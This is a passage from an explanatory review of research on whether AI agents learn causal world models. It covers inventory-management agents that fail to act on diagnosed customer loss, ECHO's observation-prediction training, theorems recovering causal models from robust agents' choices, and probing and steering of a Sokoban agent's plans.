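Replays show that this caution reduced net value. In 50 cases, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol noted after a week of shortages that it needed more stock, but the models raised their orders in only eight. When the researchers replayed such episodes with the orders described in the notes, the quarter's net value rose by 1.3 to 2.7 percent of sales.

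### Noticing, attributing and acting

To deal with customer loss, a model has to notice that orders are falling, attribute the fall to its own short deliveries, and then protect the customers. Bansal and colleagues looked for the last two steps in 323 quarters where shortfalls had delayed effects. The model linked falling orders to its own shortfalls in its notes or reasoning in 69 quarters (21.4 percent). It also extended cover to all six customers within three mornings in only 12 of those 69 (3.7 percent of all 323).

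Individual runs failed at different steps:

| Model | Noticed the fall | Blamed its own shortfalls | Protected customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, one run | day 33 | not until day 71 | day 71 |
| Grok 4.7, 26 runs | yes | yes | never within three mornings |
| Gemini 4 Argon, one run | day 10 | day 10 | day 10 |

On day 33, Claude Opus 5.5 had attributed the fall to outside demand. Grok 4.7 wrote the correct explanation in more runs than its actions would suggest, and it was not just slow to act. Even near the end of the customer-loss quarters, its cover protected only 1.7 percent of customers' product lines.

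The Gemini run included a small experiment, in which the model covered two customers on day 2 and left four exposed. By day 10 the four had cut their orders by 40 to 50 percent, while the other two had not cut theirs. The model compared the groups in writing and covered the remaining four that morning. A general drop in demand, the explanation Claude Opus 5.5 had settled on, would have affected all six.

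The comparison wasn't randomized, so the model might have happened to cover its steadiest customers. But if four of the six customers had shrunk for reasons unrelated to cover, the chance of those being exactly the four without cover would be 1 in 15.

In the customer-loss version of one business, Grok 4.7 missed evidence that shortfalls reduced future orders. It wrote the same conclusion as in the normal version, that nothing showed such an effect and that cover would stay off until something did. Orders from its exposed customers fell to between 11 and 20 percent of their normal level, but with cover off, it had no protected customers to compare them with.

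### Does protection rise where it matters?

The paired versions allow a stricter test. For each model, Bansal and colleagues measured how much cover rose between day 14 and day 88 in customer-loss quarters, then subtracted the rise in normal quarters. These are some of the results:

| Model | Cover, customer loss | Cover, normal | Difference in rise, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 0.0 |
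| GPT-6 Astra | 93.5% → 96.2% | 77.5% → 82.5% | −2.4 (−9.7 to 4.2) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.5% → 55.2% | 19.5% → 24.9% | 20.2 (−3.8 to 44.2) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23.3% → 36.5% | 13.4% → 39.0% | −12.4 (−34.8 to 9.8) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52.0% → 61.2% | 52.6% → 55.0% | 6.8 (−2.8 to 17.9) |

None of the 15 models with such data had an interval entirely above zero. Claude Fable 5.1 increased its cover, but it increased it even more where cover brought no delayed benefit, so the increase is not evidence that it had learned about customer loss.

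The test is weak evidence that the models *can't* adapt, because each model had only about 18 runs per version and the intervals are wide. Claude Fable 5.2 may have responded to customer loss, although the largest of 15 differences will tend to look impressive by chance.

The test also measures nothing in models that protected every customer early. If a model never delivers short, no customer reacts, and the normal and customer-loss versions stay identical to the end. Gemini 4 Carbon did well without finding out which version it was in. It may have learned from its training data that customers dislike short deliveries, or it may just have been cautious.

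Broad changes in cover after the first two days were more common in quarters with delayed effects (20 percent) than in normal quarters (11 percent). But the quarters with delayed effects include supplier shocks, and unreliable deliveries are a separate reason to buy protection.

### Other reasons for doing nothing

Early protection also lowers the 3.7 percent figure, because a model that covers everybody at the start has few shortfalls to write about and nothing to change. But it doesn't explain why so few of the 69 written diagnoses led to prompt action.

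A model might also hold back because it is unsure. On one business, Bansal and colleagues told Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to cover every customer from the first day and to limit its stock. Compared with earlier instructions, average profit rose by $10,616 in customer-loss quarters and fell by $9,346 in normal ones. If those figures held generally, the new policy would pay once the probability p of a delayed effect satisfied

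10,616p > 9,346(1 − p)

which means p above about 47 percent. A model that wrote down a link as a mere suspicion could reasonably have waited. It would have been harder to justify waiting for weeks while orders collapsed.

Lack of cash is a weaker explanation for the leading models. Cover never failed for lack of money in 27 runs by top models on the business used for the final test. The replays suggest the same for restocking, because the noted orders raised profit.

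Memory loss is harder to rule out as an explanation. Every morning starts a new conversation, and only the notes carry over. A diagnosis that appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its notes would be gone the next day. Gemini 4 Argon often tried to save more text than the limit allowed, and in 15 of its 54 runs it went at least 40 days without saving a note. Replaying runs with the lost diagnosis added to the next morning's notes could test this explanation.

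In 91 cases, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol gave a reason in its notes for holding back an order, but the reasoning summaries released by the provider omitted that reason. The 21.4 percent figure may therefore understate how often models made the connection.

Similar gaps appear in tasks without long delays. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma2 27B to choose among buttons with uncertain rewards by calculating a score for each. Its calculation identified the right button 87 percent of the time. In those cases, it still pressed the best button it had already tried 58 percent of the time, and the one its calculation favored only 21 percent. The model calculated and chose in the same answer, so forgetting overnight can't be the cause. Training with rewards narrowed the gap, though the models tested were small by current standards.

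*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of a model walking into a wall, in a grid with a key and a door, even though it correctly answered when asked separately that the way was blocked.

Agents can also overreact to a problem they have diagnosed correctly. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), four models managed an importer's stock for 26 weeks. The prompt described the possible causes of trouble, such as port congestion, none of which the models could affect. The models named 84 to 88 percent of the hidden problems, typically within a week, yet two of the four did worse on average than a rule that ignored all the symptoms. One of those two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, responded to a two-week canal closure by using air freight, locking in shipping rates for four weeks and placing many extra orders, and it kept paying after the canal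 reopened. Counting how often a model responds promptly, as SMB Bench does, would miss this kind of failure.

### Training from recorded mornings

Bansal and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B on four of the businesses. They replayed a leading model's recorded quarter up to a morning between days 60 and 85, then had Qwen finish the quarter four times. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it ended with more profit than the recorded run, and 0 otherwise. The four attempts shared the same past and the same random events, which removes much of the noise that makes credit assignment difficult. The final accounts also charged for orders that dissatisfied customers would not place over the next four weeks, so a shortfall in the last days still reduced profit.

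The researchers then compared the trained and untrained models on an unseen business, with identical instructions and 12 quarters each:

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals of customer protection per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters that lost more than $10,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Recognition that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

The difference in profit is $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so it is too uncertain to establish a gain. The drop in severe losses is also weak evidence. If the four bad quarters were placed at random among the 24, a split at least as uneven as three to one would occur more than half the time.

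The drop in reversals is the clearest change, but it doesn't show that the model learned why protection matters. Both versions already had instructions to cover every customer from the first day, a rule researchers had derived from the training records. Training seems to have made the model keep to that rule. The recognition score concerns hidden demand, not customers' reactions to short deliveries.

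Some reversals were mistakes about causes. In the untrained model's worst quarter, one customer placed a normal onion order after a partly short delivery. The model reversed its earlier analysis because of this order and switched cover off 31 times in two days. Customers then went short by 441 kilograms over the quarter, and the final accounts included a $4,177 charge for lost business.

The trained model maintained its protection more steadily but planned poorly in other ways. It spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, and made about 90 percent of them while affordable wholesale offers were open. In five of the 12 quarters, protection failed because the model had run out of money, largely as a result of its own earlier orders.

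### Learning to predict what a command returns

Reward at the end of a quarter says little about what each action did. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, add a more direct signal for agents that type commands into a computer terminal. Ordinary GRPO adjusts only the text the agent writes, although the terminal's replies are in the same record. ECHO also trains the agent to predict those replies:

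loss = GRPO loss on commands + λ × prediction error on replies

Training lowers this total, with the weight λ set to 0.05. Because the agent chose the commands itself, the replies show the effects of those commands even when the attempt fails.

The researchers trained three models with and without the extra term. On TerminalBench-2.0, a set of 89 difficult terminal tasks, each model made five attempts per task:

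| Starting model | GRPO | ECHO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.70% | 5.17% |
| Qwen3-8B, first trained on expert examples | 7.64% | 7.87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.17% | 10.79% |

The doubling for Qwen3-8B amounts to 23 successes instead of 12 in 445 attempts. The model that had already learned from experts gained one.

ECHO also made the agents better at predicting the output of commands chosen by another model. On one set of tasks, Qwen3-14B's average error per token fell from 0.24 to 0.07, which corresponds to raising the typical probability it gave the actual next token from 79 to 93 percent. GRPO alone raised the success rate but hardly changed this error, so the agents had learned which commands tend to succeed without getting noticeably better at predicting what commands return.

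In a further test, Shrivastava and colleagues removed the reward and trained agents only to predict replies. At the best point in training, success rose by 10.0 and 5.2 points on two sets of unfamiliar tasks but fell by 3.9 on a third. When the weight on prediction was too high (λ = 0.2), some agents collapsed into issuing commands whose output was easy to predict but no longer useful.

Later results are mixed. *Model What Matters* (Ran, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ECHO on questions that require several web-style searches. ECHO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 35.79 to 38.15 percent but lowered the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's from 18.88 to 17.71 percent. The paper suggests that much of what a search returns is irrelevant to the next decision, and it reports better results (40.48 and 22.06 percent) from training mainly on the parts that supported the agent's next response. *Beyond Next-Observation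 Prediction* (2026) also argues for choosing targets by what the agent needs to know, and reports gains of up to 6.3 points over predicting the next observation.

It is also uncertain whether learning consequences is what helps. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, studied a related method that rewards a model for predicting the next observation. In control runs they scored the predictions against observations from unrelated moments, or gave rewards by coin toss. They then tested the models on household tasks in a text game:

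| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75% | 11.48% |
| True observations | 57.00% | 37.30% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.25% | 34.55% |
| Coin-toss rewards | 52.75% | 30.41% |

Training on mismatched observations made the model's predictions much worse but preserved 89 percent of the gain in tasks solved. The trained models considered more alternatives and repeated themselves less, whether or not they had learned the correct consequences of their actions. ECHO uses a different loss and combines it with a reward for success, so this result doesn't show that its gains have the same source. Training ECHO on mismatched terminal replies would test whether they do.

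A business like the one in SMB Bench would pose a further problem for ECHO. Suppose a customer places a smaller order because of a short delivery weeks earlier. The order appears in the records, so the model could learn to predict it, but the delivery happened in a conversation the model can no longer see. Unless the notes mention the delivery, the model can only learn to predict the smaller order from other signs.

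## Finding a causal model in a trained agent's choices and activations

The experiments so far changed one thing at a time, such as a reward, a cue or a delay, so each could show only how an agent handled that change. If an agent handled every change of a certain kind, its choices would contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works. Two theorems make this precise. Researchers have also looked for knowledge of the environment inside agents by reading and altering their activations, the numbers a network computes between observation and action.

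### Choosing well after any change

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied an agent that makes a single choice and receives a reward. The agent is then told how its environment has been changed, but gets no chance to practise. They proved that if the agent still chooses well after every change in a large set, it must have learned an approximate causal model of the environment, and that the model is more accurate the better the agent chooses.

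One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor can't make random decisions there to see what happens. To keep deciding well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* extends this intuition to the whole causal graph. An agent that copes with any disturbance must know how the direct causes of its reward work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on.

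The formal version uses local interventions. These change a variable by a rule that looks only at that variable's own value, for example by fixing it or reversing it. A mixture applies one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent's regret is the gap between its expected reward and the best possible. Suppose this gap is at most δ (delta) after every mixture of local interventions. For almost all environments that meet the assumptions below, the agent's choices then determine a model in which every probability satisfies

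|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ e(δ)

P is the true probability that a variable takes the value v, and P′ is the recovered probability. The limit e(δ) is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. A perfect agent's choices also determine every arrow in the graph, including arrows between variables the agent never sees, as long as those variables matter to its decision. Richens and Everitt proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to work out good choices after any of these changes.

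### Recovering a probability from a switch in choices

Suppose an agent bets on whether a lamp will be off or on, and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if wrong. The lamp depends on a switch. In an example from *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), the lamp is off 70 percent of the time when the switch is down and 10 percent when it is up. A researcher doesn't know these figures but can ask the agent how it would bet after any change.

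The researcher first puts the switch down, and the agent bets on "off". The researcher then announces a mixture. With probability q, the switch will be down and the lamp will behave as usual. Otherwise, somebody will force the lamp on. The lamp is now off with probability 0.7q, so the agent should bet on "off" only if

0.7q > 0.5, which means q > 5/7

The researcher tries many values of q and finds that the agent changes its bet at q = 5/7. At that point both bets are equally good, so the unknown probability must be 0.5 ÷ (5/7) = 0.7.

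With the switch up, the agent bets on "on", so the researcher mixes in cases where the lamp is forced off. The agent changes its bet at q = 5/9, so the lamp must be on with probability 0.5 ÷ 5/9 = 0.9 when it isn't forced off. Moving the switch therefore changes the lamp's chance of being off from 0.7 to 0.1, so the switch is a cause of the lamp's state. The researcher has inferred this causal arrow and both probabilities from the agent's bets, without observing the lamp.

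An imperfect agent makes the estimate less precise. If its regret can be as high as 0.05, it may change its bet anywhere from about q = 0.68 to q = 0.75, so the recovered probability could be anything from 0.67 to 0.74. If the switch had only a tiny effect on the lamp, the researcher might miss the arrow. Richens and Everitt recovered approximate models in this way from simulated agents, using 1,000 randomly generated tasks with two hidden variables each.

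### What the first theorem assumes

The researcher must know how much reward each choice earns in each situation, and the variables in the graph must include every common cause. The best choice must also depend on the environment, because otherwise an agent could make it without knowing anything about the environment. The words "almost all" exclude finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much an outcome varies but never its average. Such a variable never affects the best choice, so the agent's choices can't reveal it.

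The original theorem also assumes that the agent's action doesn't affect any part of the environment that influences the reward. A bet on the lamp meets this condition, since betting doesn't turn the lamp on. Pressing a button for food violates it, because the press earns a reward only by changing what the dispenser does. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases but didn't prove it.

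The theorem also doesn't show that reward training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. For example, a learner with only the two dispensers' identical logs could not meet the theorem's conditions on both machines.

### When the action changes the environment

Pressing a button affects the environment, so a later result is needed to cover this case. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved that agents that adapt to distribution shifts must have learned a causal model even when their actions affect the environment. They also applied the result to multi-step tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state.

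A workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), uses a sprinkler example to illustrate the problem. The agent is given the month, which affects the chance of rain. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the grass. The agent is rewarded for wet grass but penalized for using the sprinkler.

To use the method in the workshop paper, a researcher must already know the direct effects of the agent's action. In the sprinkler example, the researcher has to supply the probability of wet grass with and without the sprinkler, and can then infer from the agent's choices how the chance of rain depends on the month. For a button that releases pellets, the researcher would have to supply the probability of a pellet after a press, even though that may be what they want to find out.

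A small calculation shows why choices alone can't supply it. Suppose a pellet is worth 1 and a press costs 0.1. The first dispenser releases a pellet with probability 0.8 after a press and never otherwise. The second releases one with probability 0.9 after a press and 0.1 without a press. The researcher announces that any pellet will stay with probability q, and that otherwise somebody will take it away. On both machines, the agent should press if

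0.8q > 0.1, which means q > 0.125

Forcing a pellet to appear doesn't help tell the machines apart, because it adds the same reward whether or not the agent presses. The switching point gives the contingency, 0.1 ÷ 0.125 = 0.8, but not the two probabilities that produce it. The contingency is enough to test whether the agent has learned how much difference pressing makes.

(The shorter paper with the lamp's figures covers only agents whose choices are always the best possible. Ceriscioli and Mohan wrote there that they were working on imperfect agents.)

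### Many goals in one environment

The second theorem varies the goal rather than the environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered an agent that can pursue goals with several steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal can also offer a choice between two such sequences. They proved that if an agent does reasonably well at every goal up to some number of steps, its choices are enough to recover an approximate model of where each action leads. The agent's actions affect the environment in this setting, so the theorem covers button-pressing.

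The environment must have a finite number of states, and the agent must see the whole state. The probabilities of what follows each action must stay the same over time, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent has a maximum failure rate δ, which means that its chance of reaching any goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the recovered estimate, then

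|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If a press releases a pellet with probability 0.8, the largest possible errors are these:

| Goal depth | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Making the goals 100 times longer cuts the bound on the model's error to about a tenth. Even an agent that often fails must therefore encode an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. For a nearly perfect agent with long goals, the error shrinks faster, as the sum of one term proportional to δ/√n and another proportional to 1/n. For rare events, however, the bound allows errors that are large relative to the event's probability, so an imperfect agent may have learned nothing about them.

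### A bet on ten presses

The proof again uses a switch in the agent's choices. Suppose the agent has to go to the button and press it ten times, returning each time. Its first move is a bet on how many of the ten presses will release a pellet. If it turns left, it succeeds if at most k do, and if it turns right, it succeeds if more than k do. The researcher repeats the offer with different values of k.

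If each press works with probability 0.8, the chance of more than 7 pellets is 68 percent and the chance of more than 8 is 38 percent. A perfect agent therefore turns right when k is 7 and left when k is 8. A researcher who sees this switch can infer that the probability is between about 0.74 and 0.84. The researcher can learn more from longer goals because more presses narrow the range. An agent with a failure rate of up to 39 percent would still have to switch at the same point, because the worse bet's chance of winning is too far below the better one's. But a researcher who knew only that failure rate would have to infer a wider range from the switch.

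An agent that pursues only immediate goals doesn't need such a model. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind give no useful bound on any transition probability. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If a button releases a pellet with probability 0.8 and a lever with probability 0.3, the agent will press the button, as it would if the button's probability were 0.4. In the lamp example, a single bet could reveal a probability because the researcher varied q. Here there is no q to vary, so the researcher needs repeated presses.

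Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the recovery method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agents did well on average.

The recovered model can still leave out causes. Suppose pressing a button in a room lights a lamp and opens a hatch in the same step. The transition probabilities show how often both follow a press, but not whether the lamp's circuit opens the hatch. An agent could achieve every goal in that room without knowing this, but fail when somebody cuts the lamp's wire. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

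### What the agent has to remember

In the lamp example, the researcher tells the agent what has changed, but agents usually have to find this out for themselves and then remember it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, June 2026) examines what such an agent's memory must contain.

Suppose an agent sees in one room whether food comes from a button or a lever. It then walks down a corridor to a second room, which looks the same in both cases. There it has to press the button in one case and pull the lever in the other. If its memory were the same in both cases, it would behave the same way, so it would often be wrong in at least one.

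Yamin and colleagues turned this into a bound. Let ρ (rho) be the lowest probability with which any good enough policy reaches the second room, t the step on which it arrives, and g the reward it loses by choosing the wrong device. If the agent's overall return is within ε (epsilon) of the best possible, then its chance of choosing wrongly there is at most

η = ε / (ρ γᵗ g)

where γ is the discount factor. The distance between the two sets of memories is at least 1 − η₁ − η₂, with one η for each case. This distance is 0 if the memories are equally likely in both cases and 1 if they never overlap.

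For example, suppose the agent always reaches the room, γᵗ is 0.9, and choosing the wrong device lowers the reward by 0.8. If the agent's return is within 0.072 of the best possible, η is 0.072/0.72 = 0.1 in each case, and the distance is at least 0.8. If the two cases were equally common, someone who could read the agent's memory could then guess the right device at least 90 percent of the time.

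But a memory of this kind need not be a model, because a single note, "button" or "lever", is enough for the task. Yamin and colleagues' second theorem adds goals that test what each action will do in the next step. If the agent's memory holds enough information to estimate the values of these goals, it also holds enough to recover approximately what each action does. This result is less surprising than the first, because the value of such a goal is itself a prediction about the next step, so a memory that contains all of these values already contains most of the model.

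### Good results on a single task

An agent that earns the highest possible reward on one fixed task doesn't meet the conditions of either theorem. If each press subtracts 0.1 from the reward and a pellet adds 1, always pressing is the best policy whenever pressing raises the chance of a pellet by more than 0.1. The agent's behaviour therefore can't show whether the increase is 0.2 or 0.9. The first theorem requires an agent to handle changes like the stopped opponent that defeated the Pong agents.

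Of the agents trained by reward in earlier experiments, Dasgupta and colleagues' networks come closest to meeting the theorem's conditions. They chose well on causal graphs they had never seen, but every final intervention set a variable to −5. The theorem requires good choices after every mixture of local interventions on every variable.

An agent that fails the conditions may still have a good model and plan badly with it, as Richens and colleagues note. In the grid puzzles, for example, DreamerV3's model still distinguished success from failure after its policy had lost the skill.

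A model recovered from an agent's choices also doesn't have to be a separate part of the agent. For the bets on ten presses, a lookup table could list the correct first move for each value of k, with "right" for every number up to 7 and "left" from 8 onwards. No entry is a probability, but a researcher could still work out from the table that the button succeeds about 80 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues accept this limit, and say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

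They also conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. But the theorem applies to the finished agent, however it was trained, so a model-free method might well produce an agent that meets the conditions. That agent would have learned the equivalent of a model without having a separate network for one. To find out whether an agent uses such knowledge when it acts, researchers have to examine its internals.

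### Reading an agent's plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner may make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that played on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes and four targets. The agent had no separate world model, yet agents of this type had outperformed MuZero at Sokoban.

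The agent's network had three layers. Each layer kept 32 activations for every square of the board, and the network updated them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained it on 250 million steps of play. They suspected that it kept two kinds of information about each square:

- whether the agent would step onto the square later, and from which direction
- whether it would push a box off the square later, and in which direction

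The possible answers to each question are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers came from what the agent did in the rest of the episode.

The researchers looked for this information with linear probes. A linear probe computes a score for each possible answer as a weighted sum of the activations, and its prediction is the answer with the highest score. The smallest probes used only the 32 activations at the square in question and had 5 × 32 = 160 weights. Larger ones also used the activations at the eight surrounding squares and had 1,440 weights. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

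A probe might work out the answer itself from the positions of the boxes and walls, so Bush and colleagues trained other probes directly on the picture of the board as a control. Because "never" is the right answer for most squares, they scored the probes by macro F1, which weights all five answers equally. If "never" were right for 80 percent of squares, a probe that always gave that answer would be 80 percent accurate, but its macro F1 would be only 0.18 out of 1.

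The probes that read the agent's activations did far better than the control probes, which read the board. Including the neighbouring squares helped the control probes a lot but barely helped the activation probes. The agent therefore seems to store information about each square at the matching place in its network.

The answers for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although a step was sometimes missing. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop during play. In one example, the agent began with a short route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one that worked. In others, it extended a route forwards from a box or backwards from a target, or worked on several routes at once. The routes seem to reflect a search for a solution rather than just the agent's next move.

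### Why changing the activations is stronger evidence

A probe shows only that activations correlate with later moves. The activations might be a by-product of the calculation that chooses the moves, much as the opponent's paddle in Pong follows the ball up and down without moving it. To find out whether the activations affect the agent's behaviour, researchers have to change them directly. In do-notation, a probe estimates P(route | activations), while changing the activations tests P(route | do(activations)).

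Bush and colleagues changed the activations that represented a plan while the agent was playing, and this steered the agent into forming and carrying out plans the researchers had chosen. Almost any large disturbance to the network might make an agent wander, but it would be unlikely to send the agent along a particular route chosen in advance. The result is therefore good evidence that the agent used these activations to decide where to go.

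The plans also appeared during training at the same time as the agent's ability to play better when given extra time to calculate, which is another sign of planning. This fits the same explanation, although the two could have appeared together without one causing the other.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, April 2026) reported a similar finding from a larger world, but without this kind of intervention. The agent, trained with PPO, had to find food and water and avoid predators on a 96-by-96 grid. A separate network that read the agent's activations could accurately predict its position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead. Simmons-Edler and colleagues regard this as a strong sign of planning.

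These predictions are weaker evidence than the Sokoban result. The agent often walked straight between food patches it remembered, so its current position and next destination might be enough to predict where it would be later. The network that made the predictions was also recurrent, so it carried information from one step to the next and could do much more calculation of its own than a linear probe. A better test would be to change the part of the activations that encodes a later position and see whether the agent goes somewhere else.

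Interventions have also worked on networks trained without reward. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment on a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered its internal record of the board, its predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training data.

Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence can be circular. They argue that a researcher who expects an agent to adapt sensibly to changes in its internal model has already assumed that the model is causal. The objection has less force for the Sokoban agent, because Bush and colleagues didn't have to assume that it would follow the altered plan and could have found that the changes made no difference.

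### A plan and a model of the rules

The plan that the probes decode controls the agent's behaviour, but it covers only what the agent is going to do and where the boxes will go as a result. A general causal model would also cover actions the agent does not intend to take, such as pushing a box away from every target. The LoCA agent that predicted two steps ahead had a similar gap, because its predictions covered only its usual policy.

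The agent must have learned something about consequences, because it abandoned a blocked route for one that worked. But the rules of Sokoban never changed during training. A push always moved a box one square if the next square was free. So the agent could have learned which patterns of walls and boxes make a route fail without separately learning how pushing works.

Changing the rules would help show whether the agent has a reusable model of pushing or has only learned which routes work under the old rules. Suppose boxes now slide until they hit something, and the agent sees a few slides before solving a new puzzle with its weights fixed. If it has a reusable model, it could revise that one rule and plan routes that use the slides. If it has only learned routes, it would keep planning for boxes that stop after one square. The probes could show which kind of plan it was forming before its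 first push.
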